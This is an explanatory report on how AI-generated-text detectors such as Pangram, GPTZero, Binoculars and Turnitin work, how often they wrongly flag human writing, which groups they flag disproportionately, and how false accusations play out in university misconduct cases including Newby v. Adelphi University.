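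Here L is the number of tokens. A token that the model gave a 50% chance adds 0.69 to the sum, and one that it gave a 1 in 1,000 chance adds 6.9. Language models choose likely words more often than people do, so their writing tends to score lower. The detector therefore flags texts that score below some threshold. According to the research group Epoch AI, GPTZero relies on both perplexity and "burstiness", which is how much the predictability varies within a text.

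Perplexity alone is a poor guide to whether a person or an AI wrote a text, because it depends on the subject as well as the author. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of asking a chatbot for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. Hardly any text contains both words, so the answer looks unpredictable without the prompt, and the detector classifies it as human writing. The detector can also mistake a person's writing for AI text when it is very predictable.

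### Comparing two models

Hans and colleagues' detector, Binoculars, corrects for the subject by using two similar language models. It first calculates the log-perplexity of the text as above. Then, at each point in the text, it measures how unlikely one model's predictions for the next token are according to the other model. The average of these measurements is the log-cross-perplexity. It estimates how unpredictable the text would be if a language model had chosen the words. The score is the ratio of the two:

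Binoculars score = log-perplexity / log-cross-perplexity

In the capybara example, GPT-4's answer had a log-perplexity of 2.20, which is high even for human writing. But its Binoculars score was 0.73, which implies a log-cross-perplexity of about 3.0. The words were unusual, but less so than expected for the subject. Human texts score about 1 on average, and Binoculars flags anything below 0.901, so it correctly flagged this answer.

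The detector would also flag the US Constitution, which scores 0.76. The Constitution appears so often in training data that language models can predict it almost word for word. Three of the 11 famous texts that Hans and colleagues tried fell on the AI side of the threshold. They point out that the score measures whether a language model could easily have produced a text, not whether one did.

### Training a classifier on examples

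Other detectors learn the difference from labelled examples. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) describes how the company Pangram built an early version of its detector:

1. Collect human texts, and have language models write a "mirror" of each one that closely matches its content.
2. Train a neural network to tell the human texts from the mirrors.
3. Run the network on a large pool of other human texts and find the ones it wrongly flags.
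4. Add those texts and their mirrors to the training examples, and train again.

Matching the content makes it harder for the network to rely on which subjects AI tends to write about. The third step matters most for over-suspicion because the wrongly flagged texts target the network's errors on human writing. Most other examples are so easy that adding more of them improves the network little.

A classifier can fail on writing unlike the examples it was trained on. A newer approach is to ask a leading general-purpose AI model, with no special training, whether a human or an AI wrote the text. Earlier research found this unreliable, but Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* that it now works about as well as the best trained detectors. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and the trained detector Pangram 4.1 each caught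 97% of fully AI-generated texts.

### From a score to a flag

Someone has to choose the threshold score at which a detector flags a text. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024) explains that users of the detector Binoculars, for example, can test it on human writing and choose the threshold that gives the false positive rate they want. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) recommend that institutions set in advance a maximum false positive rate, which they call a policy cap.

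Many detectors have more than two verdicts, and they reach them in different ways:

- **One score, two thresholds.** A classifier called EditLens gives each text a score from 0 to 1. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) treats scores below 0.16 as human, scores above 0.63 as AI-generated, and anything between as AI-edited.
- **The likeliest of three categories.** GPTZero estimates the probability that a text is human, AI-written or a mixture, and picks the highest. A text with probabilities of 40% AI, 35% human and 25% mixed would get the label "AI", even though the detector puts the chance of that at less than half. GPTZero also reports whether its confidence is low, medium or high.
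- **A share of the text.** Pangram labels a long text one passage at a time. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) uses the percentage of passages not labelled human as a book's AI score.

A teacher who reads "98% AI-generated" may not know what the number means. As Schnell notes, it could be the probability that the student used AI at some point, or the fraction of the essay that looks like AI writing. Even if it is a probability, it doesn't account for how common AI use is in that class.

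The text that reaches the detector may also differ from what the author wrote. Isley and colleagues converted application essays from files into plain text, then removed leftover formatting, headers and essay questions. This cleaning changed the verdict on 1,015 essays, 865 of them from AI to not AI. *SnapJudge* (2026), on detecting AI in mathematical writing, warns that software for reading scanned pages can insert symbols that AI models often use. A teacher who pastes in an essay along with the assignment question might get a flag that the essay alone would not have produced.

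### False positive rates on older writing

To measure a false positive rate, researchers need texts they know people wrote. The easiest source is writing from before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Jabarian and Imas collected 1,992 texts from before 2020: news articles, blogs, novel excerpts, résumés, and product and restaurant reviews. They had four language models each write 1,992 texts of similar length and content. They tested three commercial detectors and an open-source one based on the language model RoBERTa.

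The table shows the share of human texts that each detector flagged. The first column of results uses a threshold of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, for every detector. For the other two columns, Jabarian and Imas chose the threshold for each genre that gave the largest gap between the detection rate and the false positive rate. The ranges show the lowest and highest rates across genres.

| Detector | All texts, threshold of 0.5 | By genre, tuned thresholds | Texts under 50 words, by genre |
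|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0–0.8% | 0–2.5% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 0–2.2% | Rejected some texts as too short |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0–2.4% | 0–3.3% |
| RoBERTa | 95% | 31–78% | 29–49% |

An ordinary user could not have chosen the tuned thresholds, because Jabarian and Imas tuned them on the same texts they used for the test. The best threshold for Pangram was about 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels, so a score of 0.5 would have labeled a review "AI" but a novel "human". The results for very short texts are also rough, because there were only about 160 such texts, and in the smaller genres a single wrong flag moves the rate by three percentage points or more.

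The RoBERTa detector was an extreme case of over-suspicion. At a threshold of 0.5, it caught about 99% of the AI texts, but only because it flagged nearly everything. Its sensitivity (d′) was about 0.6 and its response bias (c) was about −2. Raising the threshold to 0.9 hardly helped, since the detector still flagged 90% of the human texts.

The RoBERTa detector was the only open-source detector in the test, and it was trained on the output of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Its results therefore don't show that open-source detectors are bad in general. Binoculars, which is also open-source, caught over 90% of ChatGPT's texts with a false positive rate of 0.01% in Hans and colleagues' own tests. But *Style as a Confound* (2026) found that false positive rates on the same academic texts ranged from under 1% to nearly 100%, depending on the detector.

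GPTZero's false positive rate was 0.7% at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, so about 14 of the human texts must have scored above 0.9. A university that used this detector and acted only on scores above 0.9 would still have wrongly flagged those texts.

### Newer tests and what a rate of zero means

Epoch AI tested the detector versions available in June 2026 on 495 passages of about 500 words each, all published before 2022 by 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the passages. Originality.ai flagged 19 (4%), 16 of them fiction. It flagged about one in ten of the fiction passages.

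Epoch AI's result for Originality.ai is much worse than Jabarian and Imas's 0.1%. In Jabarian and Imas's test, the detector flagged only 0.25% of novel excerpts, even with a tuned threshold close to zero. The company may have changed its detector between the two tests. Jabarian and Imas also used longer excerpts from novels published before 2000, while Epoch AI used short fiction. Either way, a university can't assume that a rate measured on one version and one kind of writing applies to its own students' essays.

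A detector that flags no human texts in a test may still have a false positive rate above zero. If that rate is p, the chance that the detector flags none of n independent human texts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still give this result at least 5% of the time is roughly 3/n. The table applies this calculation to four tests in which some version of Pangram flagged no human texts.

| Test | Human texts | Highest plausible false positive rate |
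|---|---|---|
| *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) | 200 | 1.5% |
| Epoch AI | 495 | 0.6% |
| Jabarian and Imas, threshold of 0.5 | 1,992 | 0.15% |
| Desai and colleagues | 9,687 | 0.03% |

Epoch AI's limit should be higher, because the 495 passages came from only 99 people. If a detector tends to flag either all of a writer's work or none of it, the effective sample size is more like 99, and the true rate could be as high as 3%.

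The most reassuring result comes from the largest test, in which Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one of the same 9,687 English documents. Desai and colleagues include an employee of Pangram Labs, and they left out some old web pages because they suspected that machines had written or translated parts of them. That was reasonable, but it may have removed some odd human writing that a detector would flag. According to *SnapJudge*, Pangram reports a false-positive rate of 0.004% for version 4. At that rate we would expect about 0.4 flags in 9,687 texts, so the result is consistent with the company's figure, but the test is too small to confirm it.

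### "Mixed" verdicts and several essays per person

Isley and colleagues calculated the false positive rate for several kinds of verdict, per essay and per applicant, for the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT. The ranges cover those three years.

| What counts as a flag | Essays flagged | Applicants with at least one flag |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram: "AI" | 0.0–0.1% | 0.2–0.5% |
| Pangram: "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4–2.8% | 6.3–11.9% |
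| GPTZero: "AI", high confidence only | 0.1–0.3% | 0.5–1.4% |
| GPTZero: "AI", any confidence | 0.3–0.4% | 1.3–1.8% |
| GPTZero: "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.0–1.6% | 4.7–6.8% |

An admissions office that acted only on Pangram's "AI" verdicts would have wrongly suspected at most one applicant in 200. If it had also acted on "mixed" verdicts, it would have wrongly suspected up to one in eight. The companies' advertised false positive rates may not cover this second policy. Pangram, for example, has advertised a near-zero rate specifically for its "fully AI-generated" label.

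The highest rates all come from 2022, when applications were due the day after ChatGPT's release. Isley and colleagues assume that practically no applicant used AI that year. A few may have used earlier AI writing tools, so some of these flags may have been correct.

### When AI has helped a human writer

In the tests so far, a person or a machine wrote the whole text. But many people now write something themselves and ask AI to improve the wording. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) tested how detectors treat this kind of writing. They took 642 abstracts of published papers in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, some from 2013–15 and others from 2023–25. They had Google's Gemini 3 Flash reword each abstract and write a new one from the body of the paper. The table shows how many of each kind Pangram and GPTZero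 flagged at a threshold of 0.5.

| Text | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts, 2013–15 | 0% | 0% |
| Original abstracts, 2023–25 | 15% | 9% |
| 2013–15 abstracts that AI reworded | 64% | 38% |
| 2023–25 abstracts that AI reworded | 80% | 49% |
| New abstracts that AI wrote from the 2013–15 papers | 97% | 84% |
| New abstracts that AI wrote from the 2023–25 papers | 97% | 85% |

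The first row gives false positive rates, but the second doesn't, because nobody knows which of the recent authors used AI. Karr and colleagues acknowledge this, yet they also say that the 9–15% flagged is inconsistent with the companies' claims of false positive rates below 1%. The figures would be inconsistent only if most of the flags were wrong.

Pangram flagged 27% of theology abstracts from 2023–25 and 2% of chemistry ones from the same years, but no theology abstracts from 2013–15. This suggests that many of the recent flags were right, rather than mistakes caused by theologians' ordinary style. Another possible explanation is that human academic writing has become more like AI writing, in which case tests on old texts would understate today's false positive rates. To check, researchers could watch people write new texts without AI and run those through the detectors.

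Desai and colleagues tested several leading AI models on news articles published after the models' release. The models flagged as AI-written 0.5–5% of the articles that Pangram had judged human. Some of these flags may be false positives, while others may be AI articles that Pangram missed.

People may disagree about whether the reworded abstracts count as AI-written, even though we know how they were produced. Pangram flagged 64% of the reworded older abstracts, which would be correct if a university bans all use of AI, but wrong if it allows students to polish their own work with AI. Changing the threshold doesn't solve this. Raising it from 0.4 to 0.6 reduced the share of reworded recent abstracts that Pangram flagged only from 85% to 80%.

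Karr and colleagues asked Gemini to rewrite each abstract to sound better and more human-like, and to make at least some changes, which goes further than the "light editing" they describe. A student who only has AI correct the grammar might be much less likely to be flagged, but this experiment didn't measure that.

Even researchers who build these tests disagree about where AI writing begins. Desai and colleagues used one collection that includes human documents in which AI had changed a median of 2% of the words, and they counted these documents as AI prose. Pangram calls a text AI-assisted only once the editing passes a certain amount, so Desai and colleagues didn't score it on such texts. A low false positive rate on purely human writing is therefore weak evidence of the risk to someone who used AI for small corrections. A clean result also doesn't prove that a person wrote the text,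 because people who want to hide their use of AI can often get past detectors.

### How errors add up over many essays

Even a low false positive rate can affect many honest students if a university checks everything they write. Turnitin reports a rate below 1% for whole documents, according to *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026). Suppose that the rate is exactly 1%, that a student submits 40 honest essays over a degree, and that each essay has the same independent chance of a flag. The chance of at least one wrong flag is:

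1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%

So a third of honest students would face at least one false accusation if the university acted on every flag. The table shows the same calculation for other rates. The last row uses Pangram's highest rate for "AI" or "mixed" verdicts in the admissions study.

| False positive rate per essay | At least one flag in 5 essays | At least one flag in 40 essays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.4% |
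| 0.1% | 0.5% | 4% |
| 1% | 5% | 33% |
| 2.8% | 13% | 68% |

False positives can also add up within one long text. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* counts a book as containing some AI text if Pangram flags even one passage. If the false positive rate were 0.1% per passage, a human-written book of 300 passages would have a 26% chance of being counted as containing AI text.

These calculations assume that one wrong flag doesn't make another more likely, which is doubtful. A student's essays share vocabulary and style, so someone whose first essay resembles AI writing will probably write others that do. Students also tend to write mostly in one or two genres, and Originality.ai's errors on fiction show how much error rates can vary between genres.

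GPTZero gave "AI" or "mixed" verdicts to 1.4% of the admissions essays from 2020. If flags were independent, about 6.8% of applicants with five essays would have had at least one. The actual figure was 6.4%, so treating flags as independent was a good approximation for these essays.

But five essays are too few to reveal some kinds of clustering. Suppose the average rate is still 1%, but one student in ten has a rate of 5.5% per essay and the others have a rate of 0.5%. Over five essays, 4.7% of students would get at least one flag, compared with 4.9% if everyone had the same rate. The admissions study could not have detected such a small difference. Over 40 essays, 25% of students would get at least one flag, compared with 33% if everyone had the same rate. But students with the higher rate would have a 90% chance of a flag, compared with 18% for the others.

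Clustering also makes a second flag weaker evidence of cheating. If flags were independent, only about 6% of honest students would get two or more in 40 essays, so a teacher might reasonably take a second flag as a sign of cheating. In the unequal example, about 65% of the unlucky tenth would get two or more without ever using AI.

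## Whose writing is wrongly flagged most often

If some ways of writing look more like AI than others, the same people will be wrongly flagged repeatedly. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, gave early evidence that this happens to people writing in a second language. They ran seven widely used detectors on 88 essays by American eighth-graders and 91 essays from a Chinese educational forum, written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones.

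At least one of the seven detectors flagged 89 of the 91 TOEFL essays, and all seven flagged 18. A teacher who acted on any single flag would have accused nearly every student, and would still have accused a fifth of them after waiting for all seven detectors to agree.

### Plain vocabulary and predictable text

Liang and colleagues attribute the difference to perplexity, which measures how hard a text's words are for a language model to predict. Someone with a limited English vocabulary tends to choose common words, which are easier to predict. The TOEFL essays that all seven detectors flagged had lower perplexity than the rest.

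The researchers tested the explanation by asking ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's. The average false positive rate fell from 61% to 12%. When ChatGPT simplified the vocabulary of the American essays, the share flagged rose from 5% to 57%.

The second result is weaker than it looks because ChatGPT had rewritten those essays, so flagging them was no longer clearly wrong. The first result doesn't have this problem, because detectors flagged the TOEFL essays less often even though ChatGPT had contributed more to them. The detectors must have been responding to the wording.

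The study was small, and most of its detectors relied on the old model GPT-2. The two groups differed in age and task as well as first language. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) criticises research on detector bias for focusing on traits of the writer, when the conditions in which people write can also affect the verdict. For example, people preparing for an exam may memorise stock phrases, which would make their essays predictable whatever their first language.

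Later research has found gaps in the same direction. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* cites a 2026 test in which sixteen systems labelled essays by English learners as machine-written more often than other essays. *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, a review about medical students, reports that across six experiments the median false positive rate was 55.7% for non-native writers and 3.2% for native ones. It concludes that a non-native student is about 17 times as likely to be falsely accused over a single submission. That ratio holds only where a school uses detectors like those tested, and detectors differ greatly.

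Liang and colleagues noted that, paradoxically, non-native writers might need to enrich their vocabulary with AI for detectors to classify their writing as human. That would be risky now, because Pangram and GPTZero often flag human writing that AI has reworded. Karr and colleagues, who tested this, warn that English learners who use AI to translate their work face an added risk.

### The same manuscript before and after editing

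Researchers can avoid comparing different groups of people by changing a text's style while keeping its author. *Style as a Confound*, by Park, Jeong and Kim, does this with 135,389 documents from 2018–2025 that non-native writers had sent to Wordvice, an English editing company. Just over half were academic manuscripts, and most of the others were application essays. Each document came with a version that a native-speaking editor had corrected. Company rules allowed editors to use AI to catch mechanical errors but not to rewrite anything.

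Both versions in a pair have the same author, subject and argument, so any difference in their scores must come almost entirely from the editing. The researchers ran 13 openly available detectors on both versions. The table shows false positive rates for eight of them on documents from 2018–2022, when hardly any author could have used ChatGPT.

| Detector | Type | Flagged before editing | Flagged after editing |
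|---|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | Word predictability | 100% | 100% |
| RoBERTa | Trained classifier | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| RADAR | Trained classifier | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Model probabilities, no training | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| LastDE+ | Model probabilities, no training | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| MAGE | Trained classifier | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| BiScope | Model probabilities, no training | 0.6% | 0.3% |
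| Binoculars | Comparison of two models | 0.0% | 0.1% |

An author whose university used the detector MAGE could have more than halved the risk of a wrong flag by paying an editor, but the same edits would have raised the risk by more than a third if the university used LastDE+. Heavier editing also lowered MAGE's scores more, by an average of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 in the least edited fifth of documents and 0.21 in the most edited fifth.

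The increases may reflect a different kind of editing from that in the TOEFL experiment, where more native-sounding English led to fewer flags. Liang and colleagues had asked for richer vocabulary, while a professional editor mostly corrects errors and smooths awkward phrasing. A grammatical mistake is harder to predict than the correct form, so removing it can make a text look more like AI. A learner's essay may be predictable in its vocabulary and unpredictable in its grammar, and detectors may weigh the two differently. Grammar seems to have little effect on Binoculars. Hans and colleagues found that its scores for learners' essays overlapped heavily with its scores for grammar-corrected versions.

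The false positive rates themselves deserve less weight than the changes. Park and colleagues converted every detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and flagged anything above 0.5. A rate of 100% may just mean the conversion put the threshold in the wrong place. The study included no AI-written manuscripts, so it can't show whether log-rank would distinguish them from human ones at a better threshold.

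The paper's appendix also gives a different set of rates for the same period, with MAGE at 21.9% before editing instead of 16.7%. As printed, the conversion for Binoculars gives higher AI scores to higher ratios, although Hans and colleagues treat a low ratio as the sign of AI. The researchers may have used the inverse of the usual ratio, but if they didn't, the 0% for Binoculars is meaningless.

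The study also had no native writers for comparison, so it doesn't show that these detectors flag non-native writers more often than native ones. It does show that style affects the verdict when the author stays the same. It didn't test Turnitin, GPTZero, Pangram or any other commercial tool of the kind universities buy. One of its three authors works for Wordvice.

### Detectors trained on test-takers' essays

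Hao (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, argues that carefully developed detectors need not be biased against non-native writers. Hao works at ETS, the organisation that runs the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. The chapter has no new test of bias and relies on earlier ETS research led by Yang Jiang. In the main study, which Zu, Fauss and Li (2025) describe in *Effects of Generation Model on Detecting AI-generated Essays in a Writing Test*, Jiang's team trained detectors on 10,000 essays by test-takers and 10,000 by ChatGPT, all answering the same set of 50 GRE questions. The best detector was right nearly 100% of the time on essays it hadn't seen, which left little room for bias, and the team found no evidence of bias against non-native speakers.

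Zu and colleagues ran their own test, which was closer to the TOEFL experiment. They used essays from an English proficiency test, whose takers are presumably mostly non-native speakers, and trained eight detectors on responses to the same 20 questions. The detectors wrongly flagged between 0.1% and 4.1% of 1,000 human essays. The essays had a minimum of 100 words and a ten-minute limit, so short texts by learners don't inevitably produce many false positives.

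The number of human essays wrongly flagged also depended on how the researchers combined their training data. A single classifier trained on AI essays from both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrongly flagged 9. Averaging the scores of two classifiers, one trained on each model's essays, reduced this to 1. However, the averaged scores missed 14 of 2,000 AI essays, while the single classifier missed 1.

These results are good evidence that bias against learners is avoidable in a standardised test, but weaker evidence that it is avoidable in coursework. For each question in the English proficiency test, ETS had between 192 and 6,438 genuine answers from people similar to those likely to take the next test. A university lecturer who sets a new essay question has no such answers. Hao acknowledges that detection is much harder outside standardised tests, and that error rates may differ between demographic groups,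 for second-language writers and for people with unusual writing styles.

Some of the evidence on how commercial detectors treat non-native writers comes from the companies that sell them. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated*, Turnitin has reported that its detector flagged non-native writers significantly more often than native ones only in texts below its 300-word minimum. Jabarian and Imas found very low false positive rates for commercial detectors, but they compared types of text rather than groups of writers, so their results don't show whether non-native writers are flagged more often.

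### Why a low error rate can still be unequal

*Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) suggests that the problem extends beyond simple perplexity detectors. It finds that trained classifiers also respond largely to how typical a text is. It argues that developers can't simply train the resulting bias away, because the detectors rely on the same typicality that puts some groups at risk.

This is compatible with the ETS results if AI essays score far enough from both groups of people. Suppose each group's scores follow a bell curve of the same width, and learners average half a standard deviation closer to AI than native writers do. The table shows what happens as the threshold moves further from the native writers' average.

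| Threshold, in standard deviations above the native average | Native writers flagged | Learners flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 30.9% | 1.9 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 6.7% | 2.9 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.62% | 4.6 |

A stricter threshold cuts learners' false positive rate from nearly a third to well under 1%, but it increases the ratio between the two groups' rates. In the last row, the gap between the rates is tiny, yet the detector is almost five times as likely to flag an honest learner as an honest writer in the other group. A company or a critic could truthfully quote whichever figure suits their case, so a university needs both groups' rates to judge the risk. It also needs to know whether the detector still catches AI essays at that threshold.

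### Autistic writers

Some autistic students and academics have said that people and detectors mistake their writing for AI. One professor who was accused of using AI to write emails believed that autism was the reason. In *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated*, Chambers and Kelley tested the idea on 59,947 Reddit posts, each from a different user. Of the 25 forums they used, 13 were for discussing autism, and the others covered subjects such as mental health and social situations. They ran the posts through a RoBERTa detector that OpenAI released in 2019 to recognise GPT-2's output.

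The detector flagged 1.9% of posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others. The autism forum posts were shorter on average, and this detector flags short texts more often, so Chambers and Kelley ran a second test on 33,216 posts, cutting each to 300 words. The detector then flagged 1.7% and 1.2%. After adjustment for features such as sentence length, the odds of a flag were 25% higher for the autism forums in the first test and 50% higher in the second.

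The difference is five posts in every thousand, but it could grow over repeated checks. If the same rates applied to student essays and each essay were flagged independently, 50% of the first group would be wrongly flagged at least once in 40 essays, compared with 38% of the second.

Low perplexity doesn't explain the gap, because posts from the autism forums had slightly higher perplexity than the others. Chambers and Kelley note that researchers have described autistic language both as repetitive and as unusually inventive, and inventive phrasing would be harder to predict.

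Posting in an autism forum is only a rough substitute for a diagnosis, because some of those posters aren't autistic and some people in the general forums are. Chambers and Kelley argue that this mixing would hide part of the difference, so the real gap may be larger than the measured one. But the forums also discuss different subjects, which may have affected the detector's results. Some posts were also recent enough that people could have written them with AI.

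The choice of detector is a bigger problem. It is one old tool that few universities would buy. Its false positive rate can be under 2% on one collection, but a version of it wrongly flagged 93% of the manuscripts in *Style as a Confound*. Its results are therefore a poor guide to how current tools treat autistic writers.

### Black teenagers and teachers' suspicion

Evidence about race comes mainly from a survey. In *The Dawn of the AI Era*, a report for the nonprofit Common Sense Media, Madden, Calvin and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,045 American teenagers aged 13 to 18. They asked whether a teacher had ever wrongly flagged the teenager's schoolwork as AI-generated. Among the 771 whose answers the report breaks down by race, 20% of Black teenagers said yes, compared with 10% of Latino and 7% of White teenagers.

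The survey measures accusations that teenagers remember and consider false, not the false positive rate of any software. About 70% of those with flagged work said that a teacher had also put their work through a detector, and 27% said that no teacher had. Even in the first group, we don't know whether the detector's result prompted the teacher's suspicion, supported it or contradicted it. *Black Students Are More Likely to Be Falsely Accused of Using AI* (Klein, 2024) reports experts' view that unfair software or educators' biases could explain the racial gap.

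Some teenagers may also have used AI and denied it, or used it in a way they thought was allowed. Black teenagers were more likely than White ones to say that a teacher had asked them to use AI for help with writing, editing or organising their thoughts (27% against 11%), which leaves more room for honest disagreement about what counts as AI-generated. In Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), 35% of teenagers still didn't understand their school's rules on AI.

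A direct test of detectors gives little support to the idea that they treat Black students' essays worse. *BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025) tested four open detectors on thousands of essays by American school students. The table shows recall, which *BAID* treats as a measure of how well a detector recognises human writing, so a lower figure should mean more wrong flags.

| Detector | Black students | White students | English learners | Other students |
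|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desklib | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| E5 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Radar | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| ZipPy | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

All four detectors did at least as well on Black students' essays as on White students', but worse on English learners' essays. Dialect may still matter, because on short, informal texts all four did worse on African American Vernacular English than on standard American English. Desklib's recall, for example, was 0.20 for African American Vernacular English and 0.35 for standard American English.

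The figures are only a rough guide because Basu and colleagues don't define their measures clearly. They say they tested only human texts, which would make every "human" verdict correct and precision for human writing 100%, but they report much lower precision for some detectors. They also didn't test the commercial detectors that teachers are likely to use. Still, if software treats Black and White students' essays about equally, teachers may be more suspicious of Black students' work, or may check it more often. A survey could test this by asking what first made the teacher suspicious and what the detector then reported.

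## What a wrong flag costs students and universities

A wrong flag does no harm if the teacher ignores it. If the teacher reports it, the student can lose months to an investigation, even if the university eventually clears them. Nobody knows how many honest students go through this, because misconduct cases are confidential and a university may dismiss a case for weak evidence even when the student didn't write every word.

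### From flag to verdict

Turnitin shows its AI score to the instructor but not to the student. *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software* (Davis, 2026), a memo from vice provost Bill Davis to teaching staff at Washington State University, gives this as one reason for dropping the detector there. A student who can't see the score can't explain it before the instructor becomes suspicious.

A student may not hear of the suspicion for a long time. *The Algorithm on Trial*, an article in the University of Melbourne's student magazine, *Farrago*, describes a student who was formally accused four months after handing in an essay, when the next semester had already begun. The evidence was some inconsistent referencing and a Turnitin report that put the essay at more than 50% AI-generated. The hearing lasted about five minutes, and the only question was whether the student could think of any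 reason why the writing might have come up as AI-generated. An honest student can hardly answer that, since the detector doesn't explain its score. The university dropped the allegation the following week.

Investigators often ask accused students for evidence of how they wrote their work. Many at Melbourne have to provide drafts, notes and editing histories, and explain their work in person. Asking for drafts favours students who happen to keep them. The University of Sydney's *False flags and broken trust* (2025) points out that common AI tools can also generate drafts and revision histories, so these records are becoming weaker evidence. Sydney tells its staff not to treat missing drafts as a sign of guilt.

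The OIA's *Casework note*, guidance from the student ombudsman for England and Wales, puts the burden of proof on the university and tells it to share all relevant evidence, including detector reports. Honest students can forget what they wrote, and the guidance is that a university holding a viva, an oral exam on the submitted work, should usually allow for how long ago the student did the work. Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool* reports that the ombudsman faulted one university for relying too heavily on a viva, which the student said took place some time after submission.

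The OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025) describes another case, in which a flag led to a more serious finding. Turnitin indicated a high percentage of AI content in an international student's assignment. The university held a viva, found the answers unsatisfactory and convened a panel, which decided that the student had used AI without acknowledgement and had colluded with another person. The student had to retake the module and write a reflective essay, and was to lose 10% from their overall degree mark.

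The university said the student had admitted in the viva to translating and paraphrasing with AI. According to the transcript, the student said only that they had used Google to find synonyms, because English was not their first language. The university had not looked at any drafts, although it had promised in its procedures to ask for them. It also never considered whether the detector might be less reliable for non-native writers. The ombudsman told it to reconsider the allegations but accepted that the finding of collusion was reasonable, so the student probably did break a rule, though not necessarily the one Turnitin's flag suggested.

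The OIA still receives few complaints about AI. It suggests that students who get a light penalty may not bother to complain, so the number of complaints is a poor measure of how often universities get it wrong.

### Newby v. Adelphi University

One American case left a fuller record because the student sued. Orion Newby, who has autism, started at Adelphi University in New York in August 2024, in a support programme for students with conditions like his. He wrote a history essay with help from one of the programme's tutors. The date comes from the court's opinion, *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026).

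| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 7, 2024 | Newby submits the essay |
| November 17 | His professor gives it a zero |
| November 20 | The professor meets him, then reports him, citing a Turnitin score of 100% AI |
| December 3 | Adelphi finds him responsible and orders him to attend a plagiarism workshop |
| December 7 | Adelphi rejects his appeal |
| July 18, 2025 | Newby sues |
| January 28, 2026 | The court annuls the finding and orders Adelphi to clear his record |

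Judge Randy Sue Marber concluded that Adelphi had acted arbitrarily and had failed to substantially follow its own rules. A New York court reviewing discipline at a private university considers only whether the university did either of these things. CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reports that the court found Newby did not use AI to cheat, but the opinion contains no such finding. *Court Rules That University Must Expunge Record For Student Accused* (LCW, 2026), from the law firm LCW, describes the ruling more accurately, attributing the result to a lack of fair process.

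Marber called the finding baseless mainly because of an email the professor sent Newby the day after the decision. The professor wrote that he had expected the integrity office to reach its own conclusion, and he advised Newby to reply that he disagreed and that the essay was not written with AI. Marber held that this undermined the accusation. The email was a slightly odd retraction because the professor didn't say he had changed his mind, and another judge might have given it less weight.

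The procedural faults don't depend on the email. Adelphi's rules entitled Newby to an adviser of his choice, but he didn't get one. The same official issued the finding and handled the appeal, and never considered the results Newby's parents got from two other AI detectors, both of which put the chance of AI writing at 0%.

Marber faulted Adelphi for ignoring those results but did not say that they were correct. They have the same weakness as Turnitin's score, and a family can keep trying detectors until one gives the result they want. Marber also did not settle whether Newby had told his professor that he used Grammarly, a writing assistant with AI features. The professor reported that he had, but Newby said he had been talking about a tutor's help with grammar.

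The workshop was a mild penalty, but a second finding against Newby could have led to suspension or expulsion, according to Newsday. He won in court, but his family spent a six-figure sum on legal costs, which few students could afford. He had asked the court to make Adelphi reimburse his tuition and costs, but the court's order doesn't require that.

Some accused students succeed without going to court. Wallace's *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments* (2026) reports that a University of Houston-Downtown student won an appeal after receiving an F over alleged AI use. Other students pay companies for help. Times Higher Education's *Academic appeal services 'target students when most vulnerable'* (2026) describes a growing industry that guides students through misconduct proceedings and sometimes helps them evade the process.

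### What the Australian Catholic University figures show

*University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025), a report by the Australian broadcaster ABC, cites internal documents from Australian Catholic University (ACU) that recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged academic misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. ACU's deputy vice-chancellor, Tania Broadley, called the figures "substantially overstated". She said the university had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals, and that roughly half of confirmed breaches involved AI.

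A quarter of the 6,000 referrals, or 1,500, were dismissed, but that isn't the number of false accusations. Some of the dismissed referrals presumably concerned ordinary plagiarism, and some of the students may have used AI without leaving enough evidence to prove it. ACU may also have found some honest students guilty. It would not comment on how many students it had wrongly accused.

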